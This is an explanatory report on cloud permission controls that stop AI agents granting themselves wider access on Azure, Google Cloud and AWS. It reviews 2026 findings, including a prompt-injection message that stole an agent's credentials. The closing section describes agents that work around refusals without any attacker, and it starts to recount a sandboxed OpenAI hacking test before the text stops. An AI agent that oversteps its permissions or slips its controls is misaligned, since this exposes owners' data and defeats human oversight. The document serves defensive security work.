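| Deployment stack with deny settings | Changes to the resources in the stack | generally available |
| Deny assignment that a customer creates | Write, delete and action operations within a scope | preview, not open to every subscription |
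| Assignment restriction | Which types of resource can use a managed identity | preview |

A condition restricts the principal that grants access, whereas a boundary restricts the one that receives it. This matters when several principals can grant access. If a condition limits the build agent to assigning two test roles but an engineer can assign any role, the engineer can still make any test identity Owner. A boundary on the test identity would limit its access whichever of them assigned the role. Azure Policy is the closest Azure equivalent to a boundary because it applies to both the agent and the engineer, but it controls the assignment of roles, not their use.

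Microsoft's blocked list does restrict the recipient, and it applies by default. An agent on AWS has no ceiling unless the company sets a boundary, but a company that has never considered agents still can't make one a Global Administrator in Entra. Only Microsoft can change the list, so a company can't shorten it by mistake, but it also can't add the six permissions that Compass Security found.

For the invoice agent, scope can limit access almost as well as a ceiling. If the company keeps the invoices and the salary files in separate subscriptions with separate administrators, the engineer who makes the agent Owner of the invoice subscription gives it no access to the salary files. A subscription that contains only test systems limits the build agent in the same way. This works only while no identity in the agent's subscription has access to the other one, because an agent with the Contributor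 role could attach that identity to a server and use it to reach the other subscription.

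## How Google Cloud stops an agent from widening its access

Google Cloud attaches *allow policies* to resources, and each policy lists who holds which role. AWS instead stores most of an agent's permissions on the agent's role. Every Google Cloud bucket belongs to a *project*, which is roughly equivalent to an AWS account. Projects can sit in folders, and the organisation is at the top of the hierarchy. A role that an administrator grants at one level applies to everything below it.

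An agent on Google Cloud therefore grants itself access by editing a resource's policy. Protecting only the agent's identity doesn't prevent this, because the identity has no list of permissions to edit. If the payroll project is in a folder, four policies can grant access to the salary bucket: its own and those of the project, the folder and the organisation. An agent that can edit any of the four can give itself access to the salary files.

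### An identity for each agent

Google's *Agent Identity* gives each agent its own principal. It became generally available on 22 April 2026, according to *Identity and Access Management* (2026), the release notes for Google Cloud's permission system. Before that, Google Cloud recommended it only for test environments.

The identities follow SPIFFE, the open standard that AWS's December preview also uses, and have this form:

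```
spiffe://TRUST_DOMAIN/resources/SERVICE/RESOURCE_PATH
```

The trust domain normally identifies the company's organisation, the service is the Google product that hosts the agent, and the path identifies the particular resource that runs it. Allow policies use the same identifier with `principal://` at the front. Google derives the identifier from the hosting resource and makes it read-only, so an agent can't choose its own name the way a program on AWS can usually choose its session name.

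Google also gives the agent a certificate, which lasts 24 hours and renews automatically. The agent's access tokens work only with that certificate, so if an attacker copies a token from the invoice agent and uses it from another computer, Google refuses the request. The person who deploys the agent can turn this protection off with one setting, although Google Cloud's *Use Agent Identity with Agent Runtime* strongly discourages it. The protection doesn't help against prompt injection, because an agent that follows hidden instructions still uses its own token and certificate.

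The older alternative is a *service account*, Google's general identity for programs. Several agents can share one, and developers can create long-lived keys for it. Another principal can *impersonate* it, which means requesting a token that carries the service account's permissions. Google Cloud doesn't allow keys or impersonation for agent identities, and by default it doesn't let several workloads share one.

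An agent identity belongs to the hosting resource, not to the code. An engineer following Google's instructions can create the identity first, set up its permissions, and add the code later with an update. If the repair agent can update the payroll agent's deployment, it can run its own code under the payroll agent's identity. Doing so doesn't change any allow policy, and the ban on impersonation doesn't apply.

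If an engineer deletes the invoice agent and redeploys it with the same name and code, the new copy gets a new identifier. The old grants don't apply to it, but they stay in the allow policies until someone removes them. By the same logic, a deny rule that names the old identifier won't apply to the new copy. But any role granted to all agents in the project applies at once. An agent that could redeploy itself might therefore escape its deny rule and keep every shared role. Google suggests granting common permissions, such as writing logs, to all agents in a project and sensitive ones to individual agents, so the company should make sure that the shared permissions remain harmless.

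Google gives a new agent two default roles before anyone grants it others. These roles cover the use of AI models and the agent's own logs, metrics, sessions and stored memories.

### How Google combines its policies

Google's permission ceiling is the *principal access boundary* (PAB), which limits the resources that a set of principals is eligible to reach. Google Cloud's *IAM policy types* puts it first, ahead of deny and allow policies. The whole check amounts to this:

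**allowed = (no PAB blocks the request) AND (no deny policy blocks it) AND (an allow policy on the resource, or on something above it, grants it)**

Until an administrator sets up a principal access boundary (PAB) for a principal, that principal is eligible to reach every resource on Google Cloud, including those of other companies. Google Cloud now lists a fourth type of policy, called access policies, and a company that uses them has to include them in its review.

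The company needs deny policies to block particular permissions, such as editing an allow policy, and PABs to block access to particular resources, such as the payroll project.

### A deny rule that covers every agent

Google's documentation conflicts on whether one deny rule can name all of a company's agents. The guide for Agent Runtime, Google's service for running agents, contains a sample rule meant to do this. But according to Google Cloud's *IAM principals*, deny policies accept single agent identities, not sets of them. The sample is probably out of date, because it names the agents in a format that doesn't match Google's current identifiers and was already in the guide when Google still recommended agent identities only for tests. According to its comment, the rule stops agents from creating buckets, but it actually stops them from creating roles.

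The company can avoid the question by denying everyone and exempting a few administrators:

```json
{
  "denyRule": {
    "deniedPrincipals": ["principalSet://goog/public:all"],
    "exceptionPrincipals": [
      "principalSet://goog/group/permission-admins@example.com"
    ],
    "deniedPermissions": [
      "cloudresourcemanager.googleapis.com/projects.setIamPolicy",
      "storage.googleapis.com/buckets.setIamPolicy",
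      "iam.googleapis.com/roles.update",
      "iam.googleapis.com/serviceAccountKeys.create",
      "iam.googleapis.com/serviceAccounts.getAccessToken"
    ]
  }
}
```

The first two permissions let a principal edit the allow policy of a project or a bucket. The third lets it change what a custom role contains, the fourth lets it create a key for a service account, and the fifth is required for impersonation. A full version would also cover folders, the organisation and other resource types that have their own allow policies.

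The company should attach this rule to the organisation, so that it applies to every project and a more permissive policy further down can't override it. The identifier `public:all` stands for every principal, so the rule covers the deployment role and the hurried engineer. It should also cover a new agent from its first request, without the agent being added to a list. Given the conflict in Google's documentation, the company should confirm this with a harmless test agent.

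Membership in permission-admins now determines who can change access, so it is an identity binding. The group should contain only administrator accounts that belong to people and never run an agent.

The rule may also block Google services that edit allow policies or request tokens for their customers. The company can exempt the services that fail, but it should exempt them by name. Google Cloud's *Package google.iam.v2* includes an identifier for all *service agents*, the identities that Google's own services use in a customer's projects. Exempting all of them would be risky, because an AI agent that the company deploys without Agent Identity can run as a service agent, such as the Vertex AI default one, and the rule would then not apply to it.

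### Permissions that a deny rule can't block

Google Cloud's *Deny policies* warns that only some permissions can be denied. Google's examples deny changes to custom roles and the creation of service account keys. Before the company relies on the sample rule, it has to check that the rule's other permissions are on Google's list of those that can be denied.

Around October 2025, Sonrai Security, which sells tools for managing cloud permissions, counted about 12,000 permissions that an administrator can grant and about 5,000 that a deny policy can block. That left 58% of permissions that no deny rule could block. Google had been reducing that share, so it may be lower now. Google Cloud says that most of its services support deny policies. Both can be true if many services support them for only some of their permissions.

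Permission names can also mislead engineers. They grant the permission to edit a project's policy under the name `resourcemanager.projects.setIamPolicy`, but a deny rule uses the longer name in the sample, which starts with `cloudresourcemanager`. When a deny rule blocks a request, the log shows the shorter name, so someone who searches the deny policies for it will find nothing and may conclude that the agent just needs another role.

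Another limit is that deny conditions can check only the tags on a resource, so a company can't write a condition such as "only if the new role is Owner". It can't attach a deny policy to a single bucket either, so a rule that protects the salary files has to cover their whole project or everything with a certain tag.

### A boundary around the invoice project

The deny rule doesn't stop an engineer in permission-admins from giving the invoice agent access to the payroll project by mistake. A PAB can block the agent from using that access:

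```json
{
  "details": {
    "rules": [
      {
        "description": "Only the invoice project",
        "resources": [
          "//cloudresourcemanager.googleapis.com/projects/invoice-project"
        ],
        "effect": "ALLOW"
      }
    ],
    "enforcementVersion": "4"
  }
}
```

Despite the word "ALLOW", the policy only makes principals eligible to reach the invoice project, and they still need a role there.

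The policy has no effect until an administrator binds it to a *principal set*. Google Cloud's *Principal access boundary policies* describes a set that contains all agent identities in one project, and a wider one that also contains the project's service accounts and workload identity pools (the groups through which outside programs get access). The wider set is better here because if the invoice agent managed to run code under one of the project's service accounts, its requests would come from that account, and a boundary that covered only agents would no longer apply. The company can then give each of its projects, including payroll, its own boundary.

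An administrator shouldn't copy the binding in Google's guide for Agent Runtime, because it attaches a boundary for a single folder to everyone in the organisation, including employees. They would lose access to everything outside that folder unless another boundary gave them more.

Several boundaries on the same principal combine in the opposite way to AWS. On AWS, every ceiling has to allow a request, so a new ceiling can only reduce access. On Google Cloud, one is enough:

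**eligible resources = (resources in the first PAB) ∪ (resources in the second PAB)**

The symbol ∪ means everything that appears in either set. Suppose the organisation has 20 projects, and an administrator wants to stop staff from copying data to other companies' accounts. She writes a boundary that covers all 20 projects and binds it to the whole organisation, which includes the agents:

| | Projects the invoice agent is eligible to reach |
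|---|---|
| The invoice boundary alone | 1 |
| Both boundaries, by Google's rule | 20 |
| Both boundaries, if Google used AWS's rule | 1 |

The second boundary has cancelled the first, even though both were meant to restrict access. To prevent this, she can add a condition to the organisation-wide binding that excludes agents and service accounts. Each agent and service account then needs a boundary from its own project, because a principal without any boundary is eligible to reach everything.

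A boundary also can't separate two buckets in the same project, since it lists only projects, folders and organisations. The salary files therefore have to be in a different project from the invoices.

### The invoice agent with too many roles

Suppose a hurried engineer, who belongs to permission-admins, tries to fix an access error. The engineer gives the invoice agent roles on a folder that contains both the invoice project and the payroll project. The roles let the agent edit allow policies, impersonate service accounts and read files. Hidden text in an invoice then tells the agent to get at the salary files. With the deny rule and the boundary in place, and assuming that Google supports every permission in the rule, its requests turn out as follows:

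| Request | Boundary | Deny rule | Allow policies | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Read invoice-4417.pdf | eligible | no match | allow | yes |
| Edit the invoice project's allow policy | eligible | denies | allow | no |
| Impersonate a service account in the invoice project | eligible | denies | allow | no |
| Impersonate the payroll service account | not eligible | denies | allow | no |
| Read a salary file in the payroll project | not eligible | no match | allow | no |

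Without the boundary, the agent could read the salary file. Without the deny rule, it could rewrite the invoice project's policy, but the new permissions would still work only inside that project.

If the engineer's roles had also allowed deleting files, neither policy would have stopped the agent from deleting every invoice. Google Cloud's boundary limits which resources the agent can reach, but not what it can do to them. An AWS permissions boundary can limit both. The company can add a second deny rule that names the invoice agent and blocks deletion, but must update that rule whenever it redeploys the agent.

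### Borrowing a stronger identity

An agent that can't edit allow policies may still be able to use a service account with more access. Google Cloud has several trust relationships that make this possible.

Each service account has its own allow policy, which controls who may impersonate it by requesting tokens for it. A role that permits impersonation can also be granted on the project, where it covers every service account, including any created later. An administrator who wants the repair agent to use only one service account should grant the role on that account alone.

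An agent can also start a server or a function and attach a service account to it. Google checks for a permission called `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs`, which does the same job as PassRole on AWS. As on AWS, an agent that can change the code of a running workload doesn't need this permission.

*Workload identity federation* lets in programs from outside Google Cloud. A company sets up a pool, names a trusted outside login service, and gives roles to the programs in the pool. As with federated credentials in Entra, an agent that can edit this setting can let in an attacker's program. Since April 2026, companies have been able to write organisation-wide rules that limit how anyone configures these pools.

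A boundary can block all these routes into other projects, but only if its *enforcement version* is recent enough. The version determines which permissions the boundary checks. If a permission isn't covered, the agent can use it anywhere its roles allow. The table combines Google's lists with the operations an agent might try in another project:

| What the agent might do in another project | Permission | Covered from version |
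|---|---|---|
| Read a file | `storage.objects.get` | 1 |
| Edit a bucket's allow policy | `storage.buckets.setIamPolicy` | 1 |
| Replace another agent's code | `aiplatform.reasoningEngines.update` | 1 |
| Create a file | `storage.objects.create` | 2 |
| Edit the project's allow policy | `resourcemanager.projects.setIamPolicy` | 2 |
| Impersonate a service account | `iam.serviceAccounts.getAccessToken` | 3 |
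| Attach a service account to a workload | `iam.serviceAccounts.actAs` | 3 |
| Create a key for a service account | `iam.serviceAccountKeys.create` | 3 |
| Change which outside programs a pool trusts | `iam.workloadIdentityPoolProviders.update` | 4 |

With version 1, the invoice agent couldn't read the salary files, but it could copy invoices into an attacker's bucket because version 1 didn't cover creating files. With version 2, it could read the salary files by impersonating the payroll service account.

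The default version was still 3 in June 2026, according to Google Cloud's *Permissions that principal access boundary policies block*. By September Google Cloud had changed it to 4. Existing boundaries with a fixed version don't change with the default, so an administrator has to update them. Setting the version to "latest" makes updates automatic, but Google recommends against it because principals might suddenly lose access. That is good advice for a boundary that covers the whole staff, but for one narrow agent, an unexpected refusal is probably less harmful than a gap in the boundary that nobody notices.

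Even version 4 has gaps. In Google's example, a boundary limits an employee to one organisation, but the employee can still take snapshots of certain data-processing jobs in another. Boundaries also can't stop a principal from viewing public files that Google has cached.

### Letting the build agent grant roles

The build agent has to make 120 grants a day for its test environments, so it needs permission to edit the test project's allow policy. Google lets an administrator attach a condition to that permission:

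**allow the edit if (every role it adds or removes is on the approved list)**

If the list contains only the two test roles, the build agent can't make itself Owner. According to SecurityBrief US, recent Google guidance recommends using conditions to limit administrative roles in this general way.

This condition, like the Azure one that lists only roles, doesn't restrict who receives them. The build agent could give a test role to an attacker's account outside the company. A boundary wouldn't prevent that, because a company can bind boundaries only to principals in its own organisation. As on Azure, the build agent must also be unable to edit the test roles, so the deny rule includes `roles.update`.

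The deny rule from earlier would block the build agent completely, because it stops everyone outside permission-admins from editing a project's policy. The company can move that permission to a separate rule and add a tag condition, so that the rule applies only to projects without the tag "test":

```
!resource.matchTag('123456789012/env', 'test')
```

Anyone who can put the "test" tag on the payroll project can switch off the deny rule there, so the company has to withhold permission to add that tag from its agents. If Google can't evaluate the rule's condition, it applies the rule and refuses the request.

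The new test identities need their own access limit, which is simpler to set on Google Cloud than on AWS. On AWS, the company had to refuse any new role that lacked the right boundary. On Google Cloud, every service account and agent identity in the test project automatically belongs to that project's principal set. If the company binds a boundary to that set once, the build agent doesn't have to attach one to each identity it creates there, and every such identity is confined to the test project, whatever roles that identity later receives.

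### Temporary grants and agents that approve them

The company can use *Privileged Access Manager*, Google's service for granting roles temporarily, when an agent needs access only occasionally. Agents have been able to request roles through it since April 2026, in a preview feature that would suit the repair agent.

The same preview also lets agents approve requests. The repair agent could ask for access to the payments database, and a support agent could grant it without a person seeing the request. A second agent is a poor substitute for a person, so the company should name people as approvers. Google has a preview feature that requires approval from more than one of them. Another preview, from August, lets a company restrict how anyone sets up these approval arrangements, which matters because an agent that could change the list of approvers could add itself.

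A temporary role is a grant, so the boundary and the deny rule still apply. If somebody approves the invoice agent's request to read salary files for an hour, the agent still can't read them, because the payroll project is outside its boundary. Changing the boundary is a separate decision that the approver may not have the authority to make.

Since February 2026, a user who sees a permission error in the Google Cloud console can grant themselves the missing permission from the error message. This presumably works only for users who can already edit the policy. A coding agent that controls an engineer's browser could use this feature too, and the deny rule would stop it only if the engineer were not in permission-admins.

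### Who can change the deny rule and the boundary

Google Cloud's *Deny access to resources* tells administrators to get the roles for managing deny policies on the organisation, so somebody with rights in only one project would not normally have them. From version 3, the boundary can also block changes to deny policies, so an agent eligible to reach only the invoice project can't edit a policy on the organisation. This is another reason to attach the deny rule to the organisation rather than the project.

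The boundary doesn't protect itself in the same way. Google exempts the permissions to create, change or delete a boundary's bindings, so no version blocks them. An agent with the right permissions could therefore remove its own boundary. According to Google Cloud's *Package google.iam.v3*, changing a binding requires permissions on both the policy and the principals it covers, which makes an agent less likely to get both by accident. The change can't replace the policy or the set of principals, but it can presumably alter the condition, and a condition such as "everyone except the invoice agent" would exempt that agent from the boundary. No agent should hold any of these permissions.

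If somebody moves the invoice project to another organisation, Google also eventually deletes the binding to the old organisation's boundary. The agent would then be eligible to reach everything until the new organisation set up a boundary. Only the permission administrators should therefore be able to move projects, just as an AWS account should not be able to leave its organisation.

### Timing and release status

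As on AWS, a policy change may not take effect immediately. Google treats a change to a boundary's binding as a long-running operation that can finish after the request does. The administrator should wait for the operation to finish, then test the change with a request that should fail.

Delays can also block legitimate requests. If Google can't evaluate a boundary, for example because the details of a new principal haven't spread through its systems, it refuses access. A newly deployed agent might fail for this reason during its first minutes, so an engineer should wait and try again before giving it another role.

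The parts of the system are at different stages of release:

| Feature | Status for agent identities |
|---|---|
| Agent Identity | generally available since April 2026 |
| Allow policies | generally available, for one agent or a set |
| Deny policies | generally available, for one agent at a time |
| Principal access boundaries | generally available since December 2024, and now cover agent identities as part of a set |
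| Agents as requesters and approvers of temporary access | preview |
| Interface for managing agent identities and stored credentials | preview since June 2026 |

Each type of Google Cloud policy now works with agents in some form, and in that sense Agent Identity is fully supported across the company's policy tools, as *What's new in IAM* says. But an administrator can't bind a boundary directly to one agent or, according to Google's reference, write a deny rule for a named set of agents. Google's sample code for creating an agent identity also still calls a beta version of the interface, several months after the general release.

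## Whether agent isolation has held on the three platforms

With its own identity and narrow permissions, the invoice agent should be unable to reach the payroll agent's data on any of the three platforms. In 2026, security researchers published four findings on this kind of separation. In the two AWS cases and the Google Cloud case, an agent running with default settings could reach data that belonged to other agents or programs. In the Microsoft case, an administrator role meant only for managing agents also gave control over ordinary applications.

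### AWS roles that covered a whole account

Unit 42, the research team at the security company Palo Alto Networks, examined the starter toolkit for AgentCore. This AWS command-line tool deploys an agent and automatically creates its execution role, a memory store and a place for its program files. Ori Hadad of Unit 42 published the results as "Agent God Mode" on 8 April 2026, according to SecureW2's *AWS Bedrock ‘Agent God Mode’*.

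The policy on the execution role contained wildcards where it should have named the agent's own resources. An agent with this role could do the following to others in the same account:

- read and alter their memories, which hold past conversations
- download their container images (packaged copies of a program and its files), along with those of programs that were not agents
- run code in any code interpreter, a tool in which agents execute code that they have written
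- start any other agent

Each code interpreter runs under its own role, which gave agents an indirect way to gain permissions. An agent that ran code in an interpreter with a stronger role gained that role's permissions for that code.

If the company had used the toolkit to deploy its five agents, each with its own role, it would have followed the advice on separate identities, but each role could have read all five agents' memories. The five agents would then have had 25 read permissions in total, compared with five if each role could read only its own agent's memory. With 20 agents, the figures would be 400 and 20.

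Separate roles would still have helped with logging and with disabling a single agent, but they would have helped less because the agents could start and alter one another. If a hijacked support agent got the payroll agent to look up a salary, the log would show the payroll agent's role reading the salary records. If the support agent planted false notes in the payroll agent's memory, the notes would remain after the administrator disabled the support agent.

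Two other barriers gave little protection. An agent needed a memory store's identifier to open it, but Unit 42 found these identifiers in files that the default role could read. Mitigant's *AgentCore or AgentSore* explains that AgentCore also runs each session in its own small virtual machine. This separates the running programs, but the memories and container images are stored outside those machines, and AWS allows any request for them that the role's policy permits.

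Unit 42 reported the problem to AWS on 17 November 2025. AWS began investigating the next day, asked for more details on 14 December and sent clarifications on 28 January 2026. It also added a warning to its documentation that the default roles are for development and testing. In a statement to Unit 42, AWS said the generated roles have a "flat permission structure" and "should never be used in a production system".

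Customers can write narrower roles themselves, as AWS says, but AWS added the warning only after Unit 42's report. An engineer who uses a vendor's deployment tool may well assume the role it creates is safe to keep.

### One message to a public agent

Zenity Labs, the research arm of a company that sells security software for AI agents, reported another weakness in AgentCore to AWS in December 2025, according to SC Media. Spcnet.it's *AgentCorruption* (2026) reports that Zenity Labs published the details on 8 October 2026, to coincide with a talk at the SecTor conference in Toronto.

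The researchers showed that anyone who could chat with one public agent could obtain its temporary AWS credentials with a single message. The credentials came from the *metadata service*, which supplies them to programs from a local network address. AgentCore still used an older version of this service that an outsider could trick an agent into querying.

The default role made the theft much more serious. It gave read, write and delete access to every other AgentCore agent in the same account and region, according to ClawBeat's *A single prompt was enough to hijack every AI agent* (2026). Cornelißen's *AgentCorruption* (2026) explains that this access extended to source code, private conversations, memories and stored API keys.

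Suppose the company's support agent answers customers in a public chat window, while only two people in accounts can talk to the payroll agent. If both agents ran in the same region with the default role, a stranger could have used the chat window to reach the payroll agent's conversations.

By February 2026, about two months after the report, AWS had moved AgentCore to a newer version of the metadata service that resists this kind of trick. According to Zenity, it did not narrow the default role until some time between June and the end of September, five to ten months after the report. Between the two changes, an attacker who obtained an agent's credentials another way could still have reached the other agents.

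Cornelißen reports that AWS does not regard any of this as a vulnerability. The improved default need not mean that AWS considers the old one a security flaw, but it suggests that AgentCore could work with a narrower role. Cornelißen adds that only the entry through a chat message was new, and that cloud teams have known the rest of the pattern for years.

Unit 42 and Zenity reported default roles with broad permissions in the same product within about six weeks of each other. It is unclear whether they examined the same role, so both may have reported the same mistake by AWS.

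### A Microsoft role that reached beyond agents

Microsoft created the Entra role Agent ID Administrator for staff who manage blueprints, agent identities and agents' user accounts, and its documentation limited the role to those objects. Silverfort, which sells identity security software, tested the role and found that it also worked on ordinary service principals, the identities that applications use in Entra (*Agent ID Administrator scope overreach*, 23 April 2026).

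A person with this role could become the owner of almost any application's service principal, add a credential to it, and then log in as that application with all its permissions. In Silverfort's demonstration, a test user with only the agent role took over a service principal that had the Global Administrator role, and so gained control of the whole tenant.

Silverfort suspects the cause was how Microsoft built agent identities. Entra implements an agent identity as a special kind of service principal, so a permission to change the owners of agents can apply to every service principal unless Microsoft adds a type check. This is an inference from how the role behaved, and it fits Silverfort's finding that Entra blocked the same change on application objects, the definitions from which service principals are created.

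The mistake was harder to notice because the Entra admin pages where administrators assign the role did not mark it as privileged, although Microsoft's documentation did. An administrator might therefore have given it to a junior colleague without much thought. Microsoft told Silverfort that it would correct this.

Microsoft fixed the main problem faster than AWS narrowed its default role:

| Date in 2026 | Event |
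|---|---|
| 24 February | Silverfort finds the problem |
| 1 March | Silverfort reports it to Microsoft |
| 26 March | Microsoft confirms it |
| 4 April | Silverfort can no longer reproduce it |
| 9 April | Microsoft confirms that the fix has reached all customers |

The fix was fully released 39 days after the report, and Microsoft paid Silverfort a reward. Entra now blocks the role from changing the owners of non-agent service principals. The role is still powerful within its intended area, since Compass Security later found in tests that its holders could add credentials to blueprints.

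Silverfort also looked at its customers' tenants. About 99% had at least one privileged service principal, slightly more than half used agent identities, and roughly a quarter had more than 100 agent identities. The share of tenants that were exposed was probably much lower than 99%, because an attacker also needed an account with the Agent ID Administrator role, and Silverfort says only that few customers were using the role yet. Silverfort's customers may also not be typical of all companies that use Entra.

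The test also does not show whether one agent in Entra could reach another, because the attacker was a person with an administrator role.

### The shared default identity on Google Cloud

The Google Cloud finding concerns agents that had no identity of their own. Unit 42's *Double Agents* describes tests on Vertex AI, Google's platform for building and running AI models and agents. The Hacker News (2026), which covered the results in March, names the researcher as Ofir Shaty.

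Unit 42 deployed an agent with Google's development kit and found that it ran under a service agent, an identity that Google manages. Google creates one such identity per product in each project, so agents deployed this way in the same project would share it. The researchers' agent could obtain the service agent's credentials, which gave it read access to every storage bucket in the customer's project. If a company had kept its invoices and salary files in one project, an invoice agent deployed this way could have read the salaries even though nobody had granted it that access.

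The researchers also used the credentials to access some of Google's own systems. They downloaded private container images that form part of Vertex AI and found files about internal Google projects in the Google-managed project that hosted their agent.

Other barriers held. The researchers learned the name of a restricted Google bucket but could not open it. The agent's token covered Gmail, Google Calendar and Google Drive, but the agent lacked the permissions those services also require. Google told Unit 42 that separate controls prevent the service agent from altering images other customers use, so an attacker could not have used this access to plant code in other companies' agents.

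Unit 42 built the malicious agent itself, so its test shows what a malicious agent could reach after a company had deployed it, but not how easily an outsider could make a harmless agent malicious. Zenity tested an attack that began with an outsider's message.

In response, Google rewrote its documentation to explain which identities Vertex AI uses, and changed its development kit's deployment process. It advised customers to replace the default service agent with their own service account, with only the permissions the agent needs. Unit 42 gives no dates for its exchange with Google, so Google's speed cannot be compared with that of AWS or Microsoft. VPN Central's *Vertex AI Agent Engine default permissions exposed a path* adds that Google has since pushed customers towards agent identities.

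### Three causes of the failures

The findings have different causes, and some have more than one:

| Finding | Did each agent have its own identity? | What was too broad or too exposed |
|---|---|---|
| Unit 42 on AWS | The toolkit created a role for the agent | The default role's access to other agents |
| Zenity on AWS | Unclear | The default role's access to other agents, and the agent's access to its own credentials |
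| Silverfort on Entra | Yes | An administrator role's access to ordinary applications |
| Unit 42 on Google Cloud | No | The service agent's access to storage, and the agent's access to the service agent's credentials |

Broad defaults appear in three of the four. They are convenient because a new agent works immediately and the engineer sees no access errors. Narrow defaults are harder for vendors to provide, since AWS cannot know in advance which files an invoice agent will need. But AWS does know which memory store and container image it has just created for an agent, so it could have limited each agent to its own store and image from the start.

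In both the Zenity and Google Cloud cases, the agent could reach the credentials. A platform can't remove this risk completely, because a program has to prove its identity when it sends a request. In September 2026, *Amazon Bedrock AgentCore Flaws Could Expose AWS Credentials* (Mascellino, 2026) described two more flaws in AWS's software for AgentCore that could let attackers run commands in the agent's sandbox and reach its credentials. AWS had moved AgentCore to the newer metadata service about seven months earlier.

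A broad default and an exposed credential make each other worse. Suppose an attacker has a 10% chance of stealing an agent's credentials in a given year, and the stolen role reaches 20 agents. The expected loss is two agents a year:

| Credential protection | Role reaches 20 agents | Role reaches one agent |
|---|---|---|
| Weak (10% chance of theft) | 2 | 0.1 |
| Strong (1% chance of theft) | 0.2 | 0.01 |

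The percentages are invented, but the result doesn't depend much on them. With 20 agents, narrowing the role reduces the expected loss by a factor of 20, whatever the chance of theft. Narrowing the role also helps when an attacker hijacks the agent through prompt injection without copying a credential.

The Microsoft problem arose because a new type of identity shared its foundations with an older one. The same overlap affects customers' own rules, such as the Azure condition on service principals that would probably let the build agent assign a role to itself. When a platform adds a new type of identity, an administrator should therefore test whether old rules cover agents by mistake and whether new agent roles reach anything other than agents.

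### Which settings would have helped

The settings from the AWS, Azure and Google Cloud sections would have had these effects:

| Setting | Unit 42 on AWS | Zenity on AWS | Silverfort on Entra | Unit 42 on Google Cloud |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| An identity limited to the agent's own resources | Prevents it | Limits the theft to one agent's access | No effect | Prevents access to other buckets |
| A ban on agents changing permissions | No effect | No effect | Stops agents but not staff | No effect |
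| Stronger protection for the agent's credentials | No effect | Blocks the reported entry | No effect | Blocks copied tokens used elsewhere |
| A separate account or project for sensitive agents | Keeps them out of reach | Keeps them out of reach | No effect within one tenant | Keeps their files out of reach |

In three of the four cases, the agent never needed to change its permissions because it already had too many. The company could have blocked agents from granting themselves any permissions and still lost its data. On AWS, a service control policy (SCP) that lets only the security team change agents' roles would even have kept the broad default role in place until that team replaced it.

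A permissions boundary that listed the agent's own resources would have worked on AWS. Under the sample boundary in the AWS section, the invoice agent could not have opened another agent's memory, even with the toolkit's role. That boundary also denies permission changes and AssumeRole, but those denials alone would not have been enough, because an agent that runs code in an interpreter uses a role that somebody has already attached and needs neither AssumeRole nor PassRole.

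The best way to restrict an interpreter would be to attach a resource policy that names the agents allowed to use it. But AgentCore did not support resource policies when Sonrai Security's *AWS AgentCore* examined it. An administrator would instead have had to check every role in the account for permission to run code in that interpreter, and could easily have missed one.

Zenity could not have got in through the chat message if the runtime had accepted only the newer metadata service. Trend Micro recommends requiring that service, but warns that any code running inside the agent's virtual machine can still get the credentials. The setting therefore protects an agent that can only fetch web pages much better than one that can run shell commands. A network condition would have stopped an attacker from using the copied credentials elsewhere. Shortening the credentials' lifetime would have helped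 less, because they were already temporary and an attacker could have sent the same message again.

Azure's role conditions and Azure Policy would not have prevented the Microsoft problem, because they control access to Azure resources, not the ownership of service principals in Entra. Microsoft's list of blocked permissions for agents wouldn't have helped either, since the attacker used a person's account and took over an ordinary application. Customers could not edit the built-in role, so they could only assign it to few people, reduce their applications' permissions, and set an alert for new owners, as Silverfort recommends.

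On Google Cloud, a separate identity with read access to one bucket would have helped most. Google's agent identities, which became generally available a few weeks after Unit 42's report, would also have stopped copied tokens from working elsewhere. A principal access boundary (PAB) would not have separated the invoices from the salary files if both were in one project. The deny rule from the Google Cloud section would not have helped, because it covers permission changes and the researchers only read files.

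Separate accounts and projects are a cruder measure, but they would have protected the payroll agent in all three cases involving a hostile agent, even if an engineer had accepted every default. On AWS, the default roles covered only one account, and on Google Cloud, the service agent's access to the customer's files covered only one project. Separation would give the company more accounts to manage, so it makes most sense for its few most sensitive agents.

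### How common the problem is

Four published findings can't show what share of companies had agents that could reach one another. If researchers tested 100 barriers between agents and four failed, they would probably publish those four and say little about the 96 that held. They could have published the same four reports after testing only five barriers. All the research teams work for companies that sell security products, which gives them a reason to look for serious problems and give them memorable names. That doesn't make the findings wrong, and AWS, Microsoft and Google all changed something in response.

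The list of four is also incomplete. XM Cyber found two other ways for an attacker with minimal permissions to take over Google's service agents in Vertex AI. Google replied that the services were "working as intended". A count of patched vulnerabilities would leave out that case, and perhaps both AWS cases, because the vendors don't consider them flaws.

The researchers worked in test environments, and none of the four findings includes an attack on a real company. VPN Central found no sign that Google thought attackers were widely exploiting the Vertex AI problem. But attackers have shown interest in the same kind of credentials. Columbus Post's *Amazon Uncovers AI-Powered Cyberattack Campaign Targeting LiteLLM, Dify and Other AI Platforms* reports that between 3 October and mid-November 2026, Amazon's decoy servers recorded a campaign against exposed AI applications such as LiteLLM and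 Dify, which included attempts to reach cloud metadata services. Amazon could not verify every result in the attackers' records, and the named targets did not include AgentCore.

To estimate how common the problem is, researchers would have to take a random sample of agents in use and count how many can reach another agent's data. Silverfort's figures come closest, but they omit the number of customers who had assigned the faulty role. For AgentCore and Vertex AI, there is no count of the companies that kept the default identity after testing and ran real work under it.

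## Whether agents try to widen their access

The platform flaws of 2026 show what an agent could reach once an attacker had turned it against its owner, but not whether agents seek more access without an attacker. If agents stop at the first refusal, a ban on self-grants protects a company mainly against attackers, but if some agents try to get around the refusal, the company needs the ban even when nobody is attacking it.

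An agent may go beyond its intended access for three reasons. An attacker may steer it, for example through hidden text in an invoice. It may be trying to finish a blocked task without knowing that its workaround is forbidden. Or it may carry on even after an instruction or a refusal has made the limit clear. Clearer instructions can help an agent that has misunderstood its limits, but they do little for one that an attacker controls or that already ignores its instructions.

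Zenity's one-message attack on AgentCore shows how an attacker can exploit an agent. In the incidents that OpenAI, Anthropic and the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI) disclosed in July and August 2026, the agents were trying to complete tasks that their developers or testers had set, and no attacker was involved.

### The attack on Hugging Face

The largest incident began when OpenAI tested the hacking skills of GPT-5.6 Sol and an unreleased research model that it had trained to be persistent. The test used ExploitGym, a set of 898 tasks, each requiring an agent to break into a program through one specified flaw. The agents worked in sandboxes without internet access, but they could install software from a package store on OpenAI's network. Many of them used the same credential for the store.

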